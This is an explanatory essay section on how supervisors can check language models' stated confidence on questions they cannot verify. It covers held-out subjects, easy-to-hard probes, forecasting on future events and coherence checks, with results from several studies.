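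Researchers can simulate questions that supervisors cannot check by withholding some answers during training, then using those answers to score the model. The simplest version holds out a whole subject or set of questions. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of correcting a model's confidence, one based on the question's topic and the other on features of the model's written reasoning. The table shows Brier scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, where the uncorrected score was 0.233.

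| Correction fitted on | Based on topic | Based on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.127 | 0.113 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 0.142 | 0.118 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.185 | 0.128 |
| PopQA (another set of factual questions) | 0.432 | 0.240 |

Corrections based on reasoning carried over better, probably because a sign of faulty reasoning can mean the same thing in several subjects. But the correction learned on PopQA gave a slightly worse score than no correction, and the topic-based version nearly doubled the score. A supervisor with only PopQA to practise on would have needed MMLU's answers to discover this. Holding out a subject also cannot show what happens on questions that differ from every available test in the same way, such as those that experts get wrong.

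Another approach is to train on easy questions and test on hard ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They also tested methods that use no labels, such as looking for a direction along which a statement and its opposite receive opposite scores. The harder tasks included checking solutions to school mathematics problems and detecting malicious computer commands.

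The easy training was sometimes enough. In the larger of two models, the probe separated safe commands from malicious ones with an AUC of 0.87, though in the smaller model its AUC was only 0.67. But irrelevant cues easily skewed the results of most methods. Most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions. On political statements, nearly all methods' judgments of factual correctness tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

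Canavan and colleagues also mixed the mathematics with claims about what governments ought to do, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the political claims. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, where 50% would mean that both kinds of claim received equally extreme scores. Every method without labels for the hard task was below 60%, including some that were good at the mathematics.

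Models can also be underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* includes questions meant to be unknowable, on which models tended to give 25% as their confidence even though they were right far more often. A supervisor who expects overconfidence on obscure questions might therefore lower a figure that was already too low. Neither study establishes what a model trained to state calibrated confidence would do. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and they acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with political claims is unrealistic.

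### Waiting for the answers

Questions about the future are closer to the ones supervisors cannot check, because nobody knows the answers when the model is trained. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, warns that a model's training data may contain the answers to questions settled earlier, and recommends testing on questions still open during training. Chandak and colleagues trained their model on events up to April 2025, then tested it on 302 questions about events from May to August. The test questions came from different news outlets, and the model had access only to articles published at least a month before each question was settled.

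Training improved both accuracy and calibration on these questions. It also improved calibration on SimpleQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are not about forecasting. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also reports substantial gains in calibration from training on real-world outcomes. These results are encouraging because a model can't have memorised events that hadn't happened. But the test by Chandak and colleagues covered only four months, and only events with outcomes clear enough for a newspaper to report. It provides little evidence about forecasts for 2050, or about present-day questions that will never have an agreed answer.

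### Checking whether the probabilities fit together

Coherence checks test whether a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability, so they never require knowing the correct answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes, for example, asking a model how likely it is that women will hold over half of the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and then how likely it is that they will hold half or fewer. The two probabilities must add up to 100%.

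*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigned probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two separate ranges for a share's return, but 81.67% to the two ranges combined, when the total should have been 78.33%. At the model's stated odds, a gambler could buy a bet on each range that pays a third of a dollar, sell a bet on the combination that pays the same, and make about 1.1 cents whatever happened.

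A supervisor could use a more demanding check on a question that nobody can settle. Suppose the question is whether a large program contains a serious flaw, and the flaw is much more likely if an outside supplier's code is faulty. The supervisor would proceed as follows:

1. In separate sessions, ask for the probability of a serious flaw, the probability that the supplier's code is faulty, and the probability of a serious flaw in each case. Suppose the model says 40% for the flaw and 20% for faulty code, then 70% for a flaw if the code is faulty and 10% if it is sound.
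2. Combine the last three answers: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. The direct answer of 40% is 18 points too high to fit with them.
3. Repeat the questions in other wordings. If the gap keeps changing direction, the answers are unstable, and averaging several may help. If it stays about the same, the model's judgements conflict.
4. Run the same check on similar programs whose flaws are known, to learn how large a gap usually goes with a bad estimate. Send uncheckable answers with larger gaps to a human reviewer.

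*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied the first three steps to seven recent models, using problems whose correct probabilities could be calculated. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their combined answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. Four of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol to a small extent, had gaps between direct and combined answers that persisted across wordings. Within every model, larger gaps were associated with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62).

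Part of that link is mathematically necessary, because if two answers that should be equal are far apart, at least one must be wrong. But answers that agree can both be wrong. If the true chance that the supplier's code is faulty is 60%, the chance of a serious flaw is 46%, but a model that gave 22% both ways would still pass the check. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

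Coherence still tends to go with accuracy. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on share returns, the rankings for coherence and Brier score correlated closely (0.91). But incoherence varied by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a large improvement in coherence may come with only a small one in accuracy. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, so a model can pass a test that leaves out such details and still be incoherent in ordinary use.

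A model can also become more coherent without becoming more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found that models with more coherent forecasts also had better Brier scores, with correlations above 0.9 for some checks. But when they adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts improved on those checks but not on others, and became no more accurate. Training a model to pass a coherence check might therefore make the check less useful as a warning of inaccuracy.

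The forecasting model that Chandak and colleagues trained became more coherent on questions reaching as far as 2028, with a 44% improvement on the betting measure. Nobody can yet say whether its long-range forecasts also became more accurate. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on forecasts that will resolve in 2028, when researchers can find out whether the more coherent models were also more accurate.
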